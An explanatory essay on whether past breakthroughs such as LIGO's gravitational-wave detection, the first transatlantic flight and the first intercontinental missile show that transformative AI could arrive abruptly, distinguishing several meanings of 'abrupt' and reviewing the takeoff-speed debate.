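# Whether historical scientific breakthroughs show that transformative technologies can arrive abruptly

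## The argument from past breakthroughs and what "abrupt" means

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence often treat past breakthroughs, such as powered flight, the atomic bomb or the printing press, as evidence about what a new technology will do. But two people can draw opposite lessons from the same event. Physicists reported the first direct detection of gravitational waves in a single announcement in February 2016. WAMC's *Growing Old With Einstein* (2016) describes a wait so long that its author, an astrophysicist, had begun to doubt the detection would ever happen. One forecaster might cite the announcement as evidence that advanced AI could also come suddenly, while another might cite the wait as evidence that big advances take decades of steady work.

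*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), argues that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history and technological change work, and much less about AI itself. This may be a little overstated, since some of the disagreement is technical, such as whether AI systems will keep improving as developers make them larger. But it helps explain why the same few historical precedents keep coming up.

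Four terms recur in these arguments. Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and Fisher and Severini require only that it do so "across a range of different tasks", which is a weaker condition. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and "gradual" and "sudden" here describe how long that transition takes.

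Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean different things. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA separates the speed of a takeoff (how quickly capabilities improve) from its continuity (whether they improve smoothly or in jumps). Many people conflate the two. The essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* grew out of its author's frustration with people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff but, when asked to be exact, meant something quite different from what the author had assumed. Another essay, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, objects that "slow" came to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff could take fewer calendar years than a jumpy one, because existing AI helps produce more AI at every stage.

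### The argument in premises

People who cite a precedent seldom spell out the whole argument. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Some past breakthroughs arrived abruptly.
2. Transformative AI resembles those breakthroughs in the respects that made them abrupt.
3. So transformative AI may arrive abruptly.

People can check the historical premise once they have settled what "abruptly" means. The premise about resemblance is harder to check because AI shares countless features with any past technology, and most of those features have nothing to do with how fast either arrived. The blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an account of a debate between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, who thinks a gradual one more likely. Alexander describes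 a game called "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new one. One player says AI will be slow because it is an invention like the computer, and computers took decades to become useful. Another says it will be fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. Before long, a player is arguing that AI will be slow because it will sit inside a hard metal case, which makes it like a turtle.

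The turtle comparison fails because a computer's case doesn't affect the pace of research. More serious comparisons also have to rest on a similarity that does. If the bomb came suddenly because a nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, then anyone who cites the bomb has to explain what in AI behaves like a chain reaction.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "May arrive abruptly" can mean that abrupt arrival is possible, that it is common among important technologies, or that it is likely for AI in particular.

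One good case is enough to refute the claim that important technologies never arrive abruptly, and a second or third adds little. Such a case shows only that some technology can arrive abruptly, so a critic could still point to an obstacle peculiar to AI, but would then have to name it.

To show that abrupt arrival is common, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often it occurs in a defined class of cases. Famous examples cannot supply one. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the AI forecasting group AI Impacts updated until 2020, lists ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of earlier progress on at least one interesting measure, and 53 more that were smaller or less clear-cut. These 63 events show that abrupt progress is possible, but whether it is common depends on how many other technologies the researchers could have examined and found to have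 progressed smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate for technologies in general "extremely low".

A claim that AI is likely to arrive abruptly requires both the base rate and a reason to think AI will differ from the average technology. AI Impacts reviews several proposed reasons. One is that intelligence might rest on a single simple idea, which researchers could find in one step, producing an enormous gain. The group replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare, so a proponent must show that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions. It finds none of the proposed reasons convincing but treats the matter as open.

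Arguments of this kind depend on AI being different from other technologies, so history supports them little beyond showing that jumps are possible. Someone who relies on them can consistently believe both that jumps are rare and that AI will probably make one, so the low base rate does not refute their position. The dispute is then about whether AI is unusual in the way they claim.

The same standards apply to forecasters who expect gradual change. A single technology that spread slowly proves only that slow arrival is possible. A technology can also arrive suddenly after a long period of preparation. Researchers have worked on AI since the mid-1950s, so even if every great advance needs decades of groundwork, most of those decades may already have passed.

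### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Much of the disagreement over particular precedents comes from the word itself. It has at least four meanings, and each calls for different evidence.

An advance can be abrupt because it jumps above the past trend. Suppose the best battery on sale has gained five units of storage a year for twenty years, rising from 100 units to 200, and the next model stores 300. That single step would have taken another twenty years at the old pace. AI Impacts calls such an event a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In computer chess records, for example, the group finds a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress.

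This meaning makes sense only where a trend already exists. When something happens for the first time, the count of such things goes from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the first Xootr scooter to leave the factory. It handles such firsts separately, because every measure that begins at zero has one, while jumps in a trend that is already moving are much rarer. A first matters more if the new thing starts high on a measure that people care about. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, with no narrower models before it, but nobody had been trying to achieve width. The group doubts that firsts often do start high on a measure that matters, since people have usually pursued the same goal by other means, and a broader measure of that goal would then show the jump too.

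A change in growth rate differs from a jump and can happen without one. Suppose a country's harvest grows by 1 per cent a year for a century and by 3 per cent a year from then on. The harvest's doubling time falls from about 70 years to about 23, but in the first year of faster growth the difference is small enough for bad weather to hide. The change would appear as a sharp bend on a chart covering several centuries, although the farmers who lived through it would remember it as a run of good years.

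"Abrupt" can also mean surprising, relative to what informed people forecast. Suppose a company secretly digs a tunnel under a strait at a steady rate for nine years. A year before it opens, engineers elsewhere estimate that such a tunnel is thirty years away. The opening astonishes them even though the digging never sped up. Surprise depends on the forecaster as well as the technology, so an event can be abrupt for the public but routine for the people who brought it about. The best evidence of surprise is a forecast written down beforehand, since people tend to remember having seen things coming.

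Yudkowsky's position, as Alexander reports it, depends partly on keeping surprise apart from jumps. Yudkowsky grants that progress may look gradual in hindsight, to someone who has learned which measure to plot. It need not look gradual at the time, on the measures that people actually care about. (Yudkowsky also expects AI to make real jumps, but that is a further claim.)

The remaining meaning concerns lag, the time between two stated points in a technology's history, here its first demonstration and its wide effect. Suppose an inventor demonstrates a new water filter in March, and a year later half the households in the country own one. The filter's spread was abrupt, even if the filter was only slightly better than the previous year's model and everyone in the trade expected it.

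A single event can easily be abrupt in one of these ways and gradual in the other three. A hypothetical new membrane for removing salt from seawater shows how. For twenty years, the amount of fresh water that the best plants produce from a fixed amount of electricity has risen by four litres a year, and it has now reached 280 litres. The first plant with the new membrane produces 400, a jump equal to thirty years' progress. Improvement then continues at four litres a year, so the growth rate has not changed. The result surprises no one who follows the field, because chemists had worked out the material's properties five years earlier and most of them had predicted the date to within a year. And since water companies replace a plant only when it wears out, another three decades pass before most desalinated water comes from the new membrane. Writers could accurately cite this technology either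 as a leap or as a slow change over a generation.

### Discovery, technology and transformation

Another confusion is between discoveries, technologies and transformations. A discovery makes something known, a technology enables people to do something, and a transformation changes society. People often introduce a precedent as one of these and then treat it as another later in the argument.

Penicillin went through all three at different speeds, so a claim that it was a sudden breakthrough needs to specify which one was sudden. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for treating surface infections. In a separate essay on how major technologies come about, AI Impacts blames widespread scepticism and misunderstanding for a delay of about ten years in developing it. When Howard Florey and Ernst Chain pursued it as an injectable drug, their first purification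 apparatus did not yield enough to save the first patient, and the change in medicine came later still.

The same essay excludes gravitational wave detectors from its class of major technologies because they have not yet been useful outside scientific research. On this view, detecting gravitational waves was a discovery that has not yet transformed anything. The essay also proposes that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value, though this is a loose pattern that its author had not tested rigorously, and the first nuclear weapon is the clearest exception. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took a whole day to carry a couple of tweets' worth of text and failed completely after three weeks. If the pattern holds, there will usually be some time before even a sudden technology changes society, although AI Impacts adds that technologies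 tend to improve quickly after the first version.

Transformations look slower than either discoveries or technologies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven of the largest upheavals in history. Writing took centuries to spread, printing took decades, and the industrial revolution came in waves over two centuries. Nuclear weapons have endangered civilisation since 1945, but ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties. Makrehchi concludes that history contains no true "singularity", a break so complete that existing laws and institutions stop working. However, the list is short, its entries are brief, and a singularity is a very demanding standard. A technology could fall well short of a singularity and still be abrupt in all four senses above.

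A person who moves from "physicists found this overnight" to "AI could change society overnight" has changed the subject twice. People can also make this mistake in reverse. The slow spread of printing is some evidence about how long businesses and governments will take to absorb AI, but very weak evidence about whether a laboratory could produce a system far better than the last one.

### Why the answer matters for warning

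The speed of a takeoff affects how much notice people would have. In a gradual takeoff, as Alexander describes it, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test how systems slightly below human level behave, and governments have time to get involved. The drawback is that no single actor controls the outcome, which results from the usual messy political and economic competition. In a sudden takeoff, most people still believe that transformative AI is decades away when it arrives. Safety researchers must have their methods ready in advance because they can't learn by trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may gain complete control over what follows.

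The four meanings of "abrupt" affect warning in different ways. People who extrapolate trends will miss a jump, but they can detect a change in growth rate if they wait long enough to tell it from noise. If experts are badly surprised, their forecasts gave no useful warning, however smooth the underlying progress was. When the lag is short, the first demonstration is a warning but leaves little time to act.

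Even people who expect a gradual takeoff expect change to be fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Alexander, Christiano predicts that it will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is a forecast of a gradual takeoff, though Christiano still gives a sudden one a probability of about one in three. Yudkowsky doubts that the four-year doubling would appear even if the technology improved smoothly, because regulators could keep useful but imperfect systems such as self-driving cars off the market until it was too late for them to show up in economic statistics.

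## Gravitational-wave detection after a century of preparation

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), a pair of detectors in the United States, recorded the waves that physicists announced in February 2016. An earlier version of LIGO had run for most of a decade and detected nothing. An improved version picked up its first signal within days of starting up, and hundreds more have followed. The improvement was public and planned. Most of the suddenness came from the way the number of detections depends on the instrument's sensitivity.

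### What the detectors measure

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that travel at the speed of light. Masses produce them by moving in a lopsided way, as two stars orbiting each other do. A passing wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that, then does the reverse. Physicists measure the wave's strength as strain, the fractional change in length it causes. A strain of one part in a thousand would make a metre rule a millimetre longer.

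*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016) reported that the first wave LIGO detected had a peak strain of one part in 10²¹. The wave changed the lengths of each detector's two 4-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. That is about one 200th of the radius of a proton, according to a companion paper on the detectors, *GW150914* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016).

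LIGO uses a laser to compare the lengths of its two arms. A partly reflective mirror sends half the beam down each arm, and mirrors at the far ends send the two halves back to recombine. Engineers adjust the arms so that the crests of one beam meet the troughs of the other and cancel, so very little light reaches the sensor. When a gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the alignment of the beams shifts and the light at the sensor changes. An extra mirror in each arm makes the light bounce back and forth, which multiplies the shift by about 300.

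The main difficulty is that almost everything else moves the mirrors too. Each mirror weighs 40 kilograms and hangs from a four-stage pendulum on a platform that actively counteracts tremors. Together, the pendulum and platform reduce ground motion by a factor of about ten billion at frequencies above 10 cycles per second. The two detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Washington State and Louisiana. A real wave must reach both within 10 milliseconds, so researchers can discard most local disturbances.

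### From equation to signal

Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 from the general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. The prediction was much less secure than people now tend to assume. Blum, Lalli and Renn (2016), in *The renaissance of General Relativity*, describe how Einstein first believed that the theory ruled out the waves but changed his mind within months. His 1916 formula wrongly allowed a body to emit waves by pulsating evenly in all directions. He corrected the formula in 1918, apart from a factor of two. In 1936 he and a collaborator, Nathan Rosen, wrote a paper arguing that the waves did not exist, but a referee found a mistake in it.

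Few physicists worked on general relativity between the mid-1920s and the mid-1950s, and many of those who did hoped to replace it with a more comprehensive theory. Senior physicists disagreed about whether it was worth studying. According to Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Editorial introduction to the special issue*, J. Robert Oppenheimer was still steering students away from the subject in the mid-1950s, when John Wheeler was building a research programme around it. A series of conferences then brought the scattered specialists together, beginning in Bern in 1955 and continuing at Chapel Hill in 1957. One of the first questions they took up as a group was whether gravitational waves were real.

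According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2018), Blum, Lalli and Renn argue in *Gravitational Waves and the Long Relativity Revolution* (*Nature Astronomy*, 2018) that nobody could have unambiguously predicted the waves before the conceptual advances of the mid-1950s to early 1960s. On this view, the prediction that LIGO confirmed was closer to sixty years old than a hundred.

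Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland was the first person to try to detect gravitational waves, in the 1960s. He suspended aluminium cylinders, two metres long and one metre across, and fitted them with crystals to sense vibrations. He expected a passing wave to make a cylinder ring like a tuning fork. Weber announced evidence of the waves in 1969 and again in 1970, but other groups could not reproduce his results. A 2016 review essay in the journal Inference describes how this damaged the field. In it, the physicist Rainer Weiss recalls that people then considered the whole field very risky.

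Weiss had been teaching a course on general relativity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and struggling with the mathematics. The students asked about Weber's work, which Weiss could not follow, so Weiss set them the simpler problem of working out how a gravitational wave would change the time light takes to travel between freely floating objects. As doubts about Weber grew, Weiss began to take the exercise seriously and in 1972 published a design for a real detector. Others had suggested similar instruments in the early 1960s, but LIGO followed Weiss's design.

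In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar (a rapidly spinning dead star that emits regular radio pulses) in orbit around another star. Later measurements showed the orbit shrinking as the pair lost energy, which was strong evidence that gravitational waves existed. From then on, the main uncertainty was whether anyone could build an instrument sensitive enough to detect them directly.

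The detection depended heavily on money. Inference traces the funding back to a $53,000 grant in 1975, enough for Weiss, one junior researcher and some equipment. The National Science Foundation, the American agency that paid for LIGO, approved a development plan in 1984 but provided no money for it. Congress at first refused to fund construction, then approved $30 million in 1991, and work on the two sites began only in late 1994. By the time the detection was announced, the project had cost $1.1 billion.

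Many astronomers opposed LIGO. In 1991 the astrophysicist Tony Tyson wrote to 70 who seemed likely to have thought about it, and the 60 who replied were against it by four to one. Many of the objections were about cost, timing and how much anyone would learn from a signal, so the replies were not a forecast that detection would never happen. But the critics had reason to doubt LIGO's early chances. The sociologist Harry Collins notes that the best predictions of what its first version would detect were "zero or close to zero".

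Those predictions were right. The first version, now called initial LIGO, ran from 2001 to 2010 without a detection. Its builders had always planned a series of increasingly sensitive instruments, and work on the next, Advanced LIGO, had started in 2008. Engineers kept the buildings and vacuum chambers but replaced nearly everything inside them. Compared with initial LIGO's last run, noise fell by a factor of three to four in the detectors' most sensitive band and by a factor of nearly 100 at 50 cycles per second.

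The signal arrived on 14 September 2015. It lasted about a fifth of a second and reached Louisiana 7 milliseconds before Washington State. Automatic searches flagged it within three minutes. Its shape matched the theoretical prediction for two black holes, about 36 and 29 times the mass of the sun, spiralling together and merging 1.3 billion light years away. Abbott and colleagues estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 203,000 years. They checked the detection for months before announcing it on 11 February 2016.

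The length of the preparation depends on where one starts counting. The signal came 99 years after Einstein's first prediction, 58 years after the Chapel Hill conference, 43 years after Weiss's design, 21 years after construction began and 7 years after the start of the upgrade. Someone could therefore use the detection to argue either that breakthroughs take a century or that they come quickly. However, the 99 years include about thirty in which very little happened, and the upgrade would have been impossible without the earlier work.

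### Why a modest gain ended the silence

The strain of a gravitational wave is inversely proportional to distance, so a wave from twice as far away is half as strong. In *The universe has a high (but not infinite) Sleep Number*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he first guessed, wrongly, that the strength fell with the square of the distance, as the brightness of a lamp does. The wave's energy does fall that way, but LIGO responds to the strain, which varies with the square root of the energy.

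An upgrade that halves the noise therefore lets the detector pick up the same kind of event from twice as far away. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, so it contains about eight times as many events. A tenfold gain in sensitivity gives a thousand times the volume. If LIGO had responded to energy instead, a tenfold gain would have extended its reach only about threefold and the volume it covers about 32-fold.

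The expected number of detections, N, is the product of three things:

N = rate of events per unit of volume × volume searched × observing time

The actual number varies around N by chance. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−N), so the probability of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−N). This is about 10 per cent when N is 0.1, 63 per cent when N is 1, and 95 per cent when N is 3.

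Before the upgrade, the LIGO team and the team behind Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, published estimates of N in *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010). They were most confident about pairs of neutron stars (collapsed stars lighter than black holes), because astronomers had observed several pairs in our galaxy. Their realistic estimate for the initial detectors was 0.02 detections a year, or one every fifty years. The table below starts from that figure and shows how it changes if only sensitivity improves.

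| Sensitivity, compared with the initial detectors | Volume searched | Expected detections in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.54 | 42% |
| 5 | 125 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | over 99.99% |

The first column has no jumps. Engineers could move down it at a steady pace, and the only visible result would be several years without detections followed by a rush of them. The chance of a detection within a year rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent while sensitivity grows by a factor of only 2.8, whatever the underlying rate of events. The old detector would have to run 22 times as long to achieve the same result, because N grows only in direct proportion to time.

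The planned improvement was slightly larger than the last row of the table. Abadie and colleagues calculated that the initial detectors could pick up an ideally placed pair of neutron stars at up to 33 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), and that the advanced ones would reach 445. That is 13.5 times the distance and about 2,450 times the volume. Accordingly, their realistic estimate rose from 0.02 detections a year to 40. (The ratio of those two figures is only 2,000 because they rounded both.)

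Advanced LIGO made the first detection while still well short of its full design sensitivity. It was three to five times as sensitive as initial LIGO in its best band, a gain in the middle rows of the table. Even so, the paper on the detectors reports that the first 16 days of data covered more volume multiplied by time than all the earlier runs combined. This is expected from the cube law, by which 16 days are worth 432 days of the old detector with a threefold gain and nearly three years with a fourfold gain. Initial LIGO would have missed the wave of 14 September in its last run.

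### What specialists had forecast

The realistic figures were only the middle of a very wide range. Abadie and colleagues gave these estimates of detections per year for pairs of neutron stars, pairs of black holes and mixed pairs:

| Type of pair | Detectors | Low | Realistic | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutron stars | Initial | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Two neutron stars | Advanced | 0.4 | 40 | 400 |
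| Neutron star and black hole | Initial | 0.00007 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Neutron star and black hole | Advanced | 0.2 | 10 | 300 |
| Two black holes | Initial | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Two black holes | Advanced | 0.4 | 20 | 1,000 |

The high estimates of the detection rate for the advanced detectors are at least a thousand times the low ones. A useful forecast was still possible because, under the cube law, a thousandfold error in the rate means only a tenfold error in the sensitivity needed, and the engineers had planned roughly a tenfold improvement. For pairs of neutron stars, even the low estimate for the advanced detectors is above the high estimate for the initial ones. If all three types of pair had been as rare as the low estimates, the advanced detectors at full sensitivity would still have averaged one detection a year, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the first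 year.

Specialists could therefore predict a detection fairly confidently without knowing how common the events were. In *The First Two Years of Electromagnetic Follow-Up with Advanced LIGO and Virgo*, Singer, Price and colleagues (2014) expected the first direct detections "later this decade". They listed LIGO's planned range for neutron-star pairs, averaged over all positions in the sky: 40 to 80 megaparsecs in a three-month run in 2015, 80 to 120 in a six-month run in 2016–17, and 200 at full design, scheduled for 2019.

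We can use these ranges to calculate what a careful forecaster should have expected. At 200 megaparsecs the realistic rate is 40 neutron-star detections a year. Scaling by the cube of the range gives between 0.08 and 0.64 expected detections for the 2015 run, or an 8 to 47 per cent chance of at least one. For the 2016–17 run the chance is between 72 and 99 per cent. Both calculations treat every day as usable, but the detectors are often offline, which lowers the figures somewhat. In August 2015, the month before the signal, *Rapid Bayesian position reconstruction for gravitational-wave transients* (2015) noted that LIGO would probably reach the upper end of its range for the first run. Based on neutron stars alone, a detection in 2015 would have been somewhat early, and a failure to detect anything by the end of 2017 would have been surprising.

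The first signal came from black holes, whose numbers were much less certain, and it came almost at once. The chance of seeing a black-hole pair in the first 16 days of data was very roughly 5 per cent under the realistic estimate of their numbers and over 90 per cent under the high estimate. So the signal was evidence that such mergers were common, or that the black holes were heavier than the 2010 calculation had assumed, since heavier pairs produce stronger waves. They were about three times as heavy. Specialists were right that a detection was coming soon, but the source and the exact timing were partly luck.

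Earlier forecasts had been much worse. The theoretical physicist Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, bet that physicists would detect gravitational waves before 1988, and lost (Carroll, 2016, *Gravitational Waves at Last*). A few years before the detection was announced, the physicist Sean Carroll predicted that it would come within five years, and got "a hard time" for it. He defends his prediction by arguing that Advanced LIGO was the first instrument for which finding nothing would have been more surprising than finding gravitational waves. The 2010 estimates support this and also show why Thorne's bet was a poor one. By those estimates, even initial LIGO had only a small chance of success, and in 1988 nobody had built a detector nearly as sensitive.

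Some people remained cautious even after the announcement. Aaronson put the chance that the result would still stand six months later at 97 per cent. The editor who had handled the discovery paper at *Physical Review Letters* offered to bet three cases of wine against one bottle that it would. Aaronson was reluctant to go higher because in 2014 a team using the BICEP2 telescope had announced traces of gravitational waves from the early universe, and then could not distinguish the signal from dust in our own galaxy. By 2016 at least two prominent announcements in the field, BICEP2's and Weber's, had not held up, so a person who judged the new one by its headline had good reason for doubt. The details, such as the match between two distant detectors, gave much stronger reasons to believe it.

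### How abrupt it was

The detection looks abrupt by some of the four meanings of the word and gradual by others.

Sensitivity is a better measure of a jump above the past trend than the number of direct detections, which went from zero to one, as with any first. Whether sensitivity jumped depends on how one treats the years when LIGO was shut for rebuilding. Compared with the previous run, sensitivity in the main band rose three- to fivefold in one step. Spread over the five years between the two runs, however, that gain is close to the pace in the published schedule, which called for a further gain of 2.5 to 5 times by 2019. A chart of working detectors shows a step, but such a step appears whenever people improve a machine by shutting it down and rebuilding it.

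The rate of detections rose, but there is no clear sign of a lasting change in how fast the detectors improved. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue from the LIGO and Virgo teams and the team behind KAGRA, a detector in Japan, lists 390 candidates in the data up to January 2025, each with at least a 50 per cent chance of being a real event. Of these, 161 came from less than ten months of observing, more than one every two days. That count alone does not show that the technology suddenly started to improve faster. Under the cube law, even steady improvement produces an accelerating count, because the detectors pick up events from a growing volume of space.

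The detection astonished the public, who learned of it in a single day, and *Growing Old With Einstein* shows that even its astrophysicist author had had doubts. But the people building LIGO had long been publishing tables of expected detections, and they had forecast the event to within a few years.

Gravitational-wave detection has had no wide social effect, so nobody can yet measure the time from first detection to such an effect. It affected astronomy quickly. A decade after the first signal, *The Chirp-Mass Ladder* (Tiwari, 2026) used 256 black-hole mergers to look for signs that some black holes had formed in earlier mergers.

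### Whether AI has an equivalent

Three pieces of knowledge made the detection foreseeable. General relativity predicted how strong a wave a given pair of stars would produce at a given distance. Astronomers had poor estimates of how often such pairs merged. Engineers could measure the noise in their detectors at any time, so they knew how much more sensitive the detectors had to become.

AI has something like the last of these. Researchers can measure how much computing power their systems use and how well they score on tests, and often these improve fairly steadily. A few narrow goals also have a definite threshold. In chess, ratings put programs and human champions on a single scale, so people could see how large the remaining gap was. But no accepted theory gives the amount of computing power, or the test score, at which AI would become transformative. A forecaster who says that current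 systems are halfway there is estimating where the threshold lies as well as how fast AI is improving. LIGO's engineers also had to estimate their threshold to some extent, since they did not know the rate of mergers, but they could show that their uncertainty amounted to about a factor of ten in sensitivity, and nobody has shown anything comparable for AI.

In this respect LIGO may be unusual even among breakthroughs. In the AI Impacts essay *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) finds that experts typically disagree about which methods will work until one of them does. The essay does not count gravitational-wave detectors as a major technology. Korzekwa expects AI to follow the same pattern, but puts the chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong at about half. If Korzekwa is right, experts will probably agree less about methods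 before transformative AI arrives than physicists did before 2015.

People who expect AI to arrive suddenly can still learn from LIGO that a long run of failures may be very weak evidence of how far off success is. Adding the realistic estimates for all three types of pair gives about a three in four chance that the initial detectors would have found nothing even if they had run continuously for nine years at their best sensitivity. Detecting nothing was therefore the expected result, and it was no reason to think that the next instrument would fail. Similarly, if AI systems have never managed some important task, that record alone is weak evidence that they are many years from doing it, and they may be one ordinary improvement away.

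But a record of zero also fits a search that will never succeed. Carroll lists five big targets that physicists in related fields had at the start of the 2010s: to discover the Higgs boson, detect gravitational waves directly, observe dark matter directly, find evidence of rapid expansion in the early universe, and discover a particle outside the standard theory. By early 2016 they had reached the first two. The other three still had no successes, just as LIGO had none in 2010, and those records alone could not show which target was close. LIGO stood apart because physicists had calculated how strong the signal would be. Without something similar for AI, a forecaster can use LIGO to dismiss the argument "it has never happened, so it is far off", but not to argue that success is near.

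Two deeper differences also weaken the comparison with AI. Gravitational waves were already passing through the Earth, and LIGO only had to become sensitive enough to detect them, whereas transformative AI has to be built. A detector also goes abruptly from finding nothing to finding something, whereas a slightly worse AI system can usually do slightly less useful work. The comparison therefore fits tasks in which partial success is worthless better than it fits the economy as a whole, where businesses can use a system that is usually right if people check its work.

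Even if AI did behave like LIGO, its arrival would differ from the sudden takeoff people usually have in mind, which almost nobody sees coming. The measurements that mattered would improve step by step for years while the visible results stayed near zero. People who followed those measurements would expect success within a few years, and most others would be surprised. LIGO's insiders published their measurements and forecasts, so outsiders could have had the same warning, but a private company working on AI might not publish its own.

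## How gradual improvement produces a sudden result

LIGO's detections began suddenly because the volume of space that a detector searches grows with the cube of its sensitivity. Other technologies have advanced suddenly for different reasons. A new machine may improve for years before it can compete with the old one. A physical process may become self-sustaining. Scientists may discover a new principle, or somebody may fund something far more extreme than anyone had wanted before. Several of these causes can combine, as they did with the atomic bomb.

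A threshold effect is a sudden change in a result when a gradually changing input passes a critical value. Forecasting one requires knowing the input's present level, its rate of change and the critical value. If the input stands at 60, rises by 5 a year and must reach 100, the change is eight years away. People who watch the input without knowing the critical value can tell that a change may be coming, but not when.

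### Aircraft and the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. AI Impacts tracks the record speed from 1841 to 1909 using the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. By 1909 the record was about 26 knots (a knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour), and it had been rising by roughly a fifth of a knot a year. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of progress, reaching that speed would have taken another 351 years.

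The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aircraft could now fly far enough to cross the ocean, not because they had suddenly become faster. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains the mechanism in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the group's findings. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have carried enough fuel to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aircraft speed rose for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, and the first crossing then added all of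 that progress to the record at once.

This gives a simple rule. Let T be the date on which the aircraft's range first equals the width of the ocean. Then:

size of jump = aircraft speed at T ÷ liner speed at T

In 1919 the jump in speed was 106 ÷ 26, or about fourfold. Range determined only when the jump came, and its size depended on the speeds of aircraft and liners at that time. Suppose the speed an aircraft could sustain rose in a straight line from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, while liners stayed at 26. If engineers had achieved the necessary range in 1911, the jump would have been about 2.5-fold. If they had needed until 1927, it would have been more than fivefold. Slower progress in range would therefore have made the jump in speed larger.

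If the ratio is one or less when the new machine qualifies, there is no jump. The new machine starts out no better than the old one and later overtakes it by a small margin, after which the record rises faster. Something like this happened with cars. Grace (2015) reports in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that the first turbojet cars to beat cars with ordinary engines were not much faster, but their speeds then climbed more steeply. The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and soon after the first jet-propelled car it was rising by 164. Grace is unsure why the change took this form. One likely reason is that even a slow turbojet car could attempt the record, whereas a short-range aeroplane could not attempt to cross the Atlantic.

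An observer with a map and figures for the speed and range of aircraft could have foreseen the jump of 1919. The crossing was also a public goal, for which the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize before the First World War. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew crossed in several stages over more than ten days, but their longest stage covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours. The date of the jump was harder to predict than its size, because the war suspended the contest.

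The transatlantic telegraph overtook ships in a similar way. Telegraphs already worked on land, but nobody had a working cable across the Atlantic before 1858, and a message from New York to London took over a week by sea. The first cable was slow, and Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. So the cable made short messages far faster but may not have sped up long ones at all.

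### Why the first intercontinental missile had to be fast

A slow aeroplane can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel, but a slow ballistic missile cannot. Its engines burn only at the start of the flight. After that it coasts like a thrown stone, so its speed when the engines stop determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees (the best angle) with speed v travels a distance

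D = v² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Its speed over the ground is v ÷ √2, which equals √(gD ÷ 2). For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this comes to about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots.

The Soviet R-7 made the first successful intercontinental flight in August 1957, probably at about 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7 about 500 years ahead of the trend. The missile's exact speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion that the jump was large. It would have been less than a hundred years ahead only if it had travelled at under 2,314 knots over the ground, and at that speed it would have come down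 within 300 kilometres.

The jump was not physically inevitable, however. Grace points out that it would not have happened if aircraft had reached similar speeds before rockets reached intercontinental range. It happened because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and could not qualify for the record until they reached that range, when they were already far ahead.

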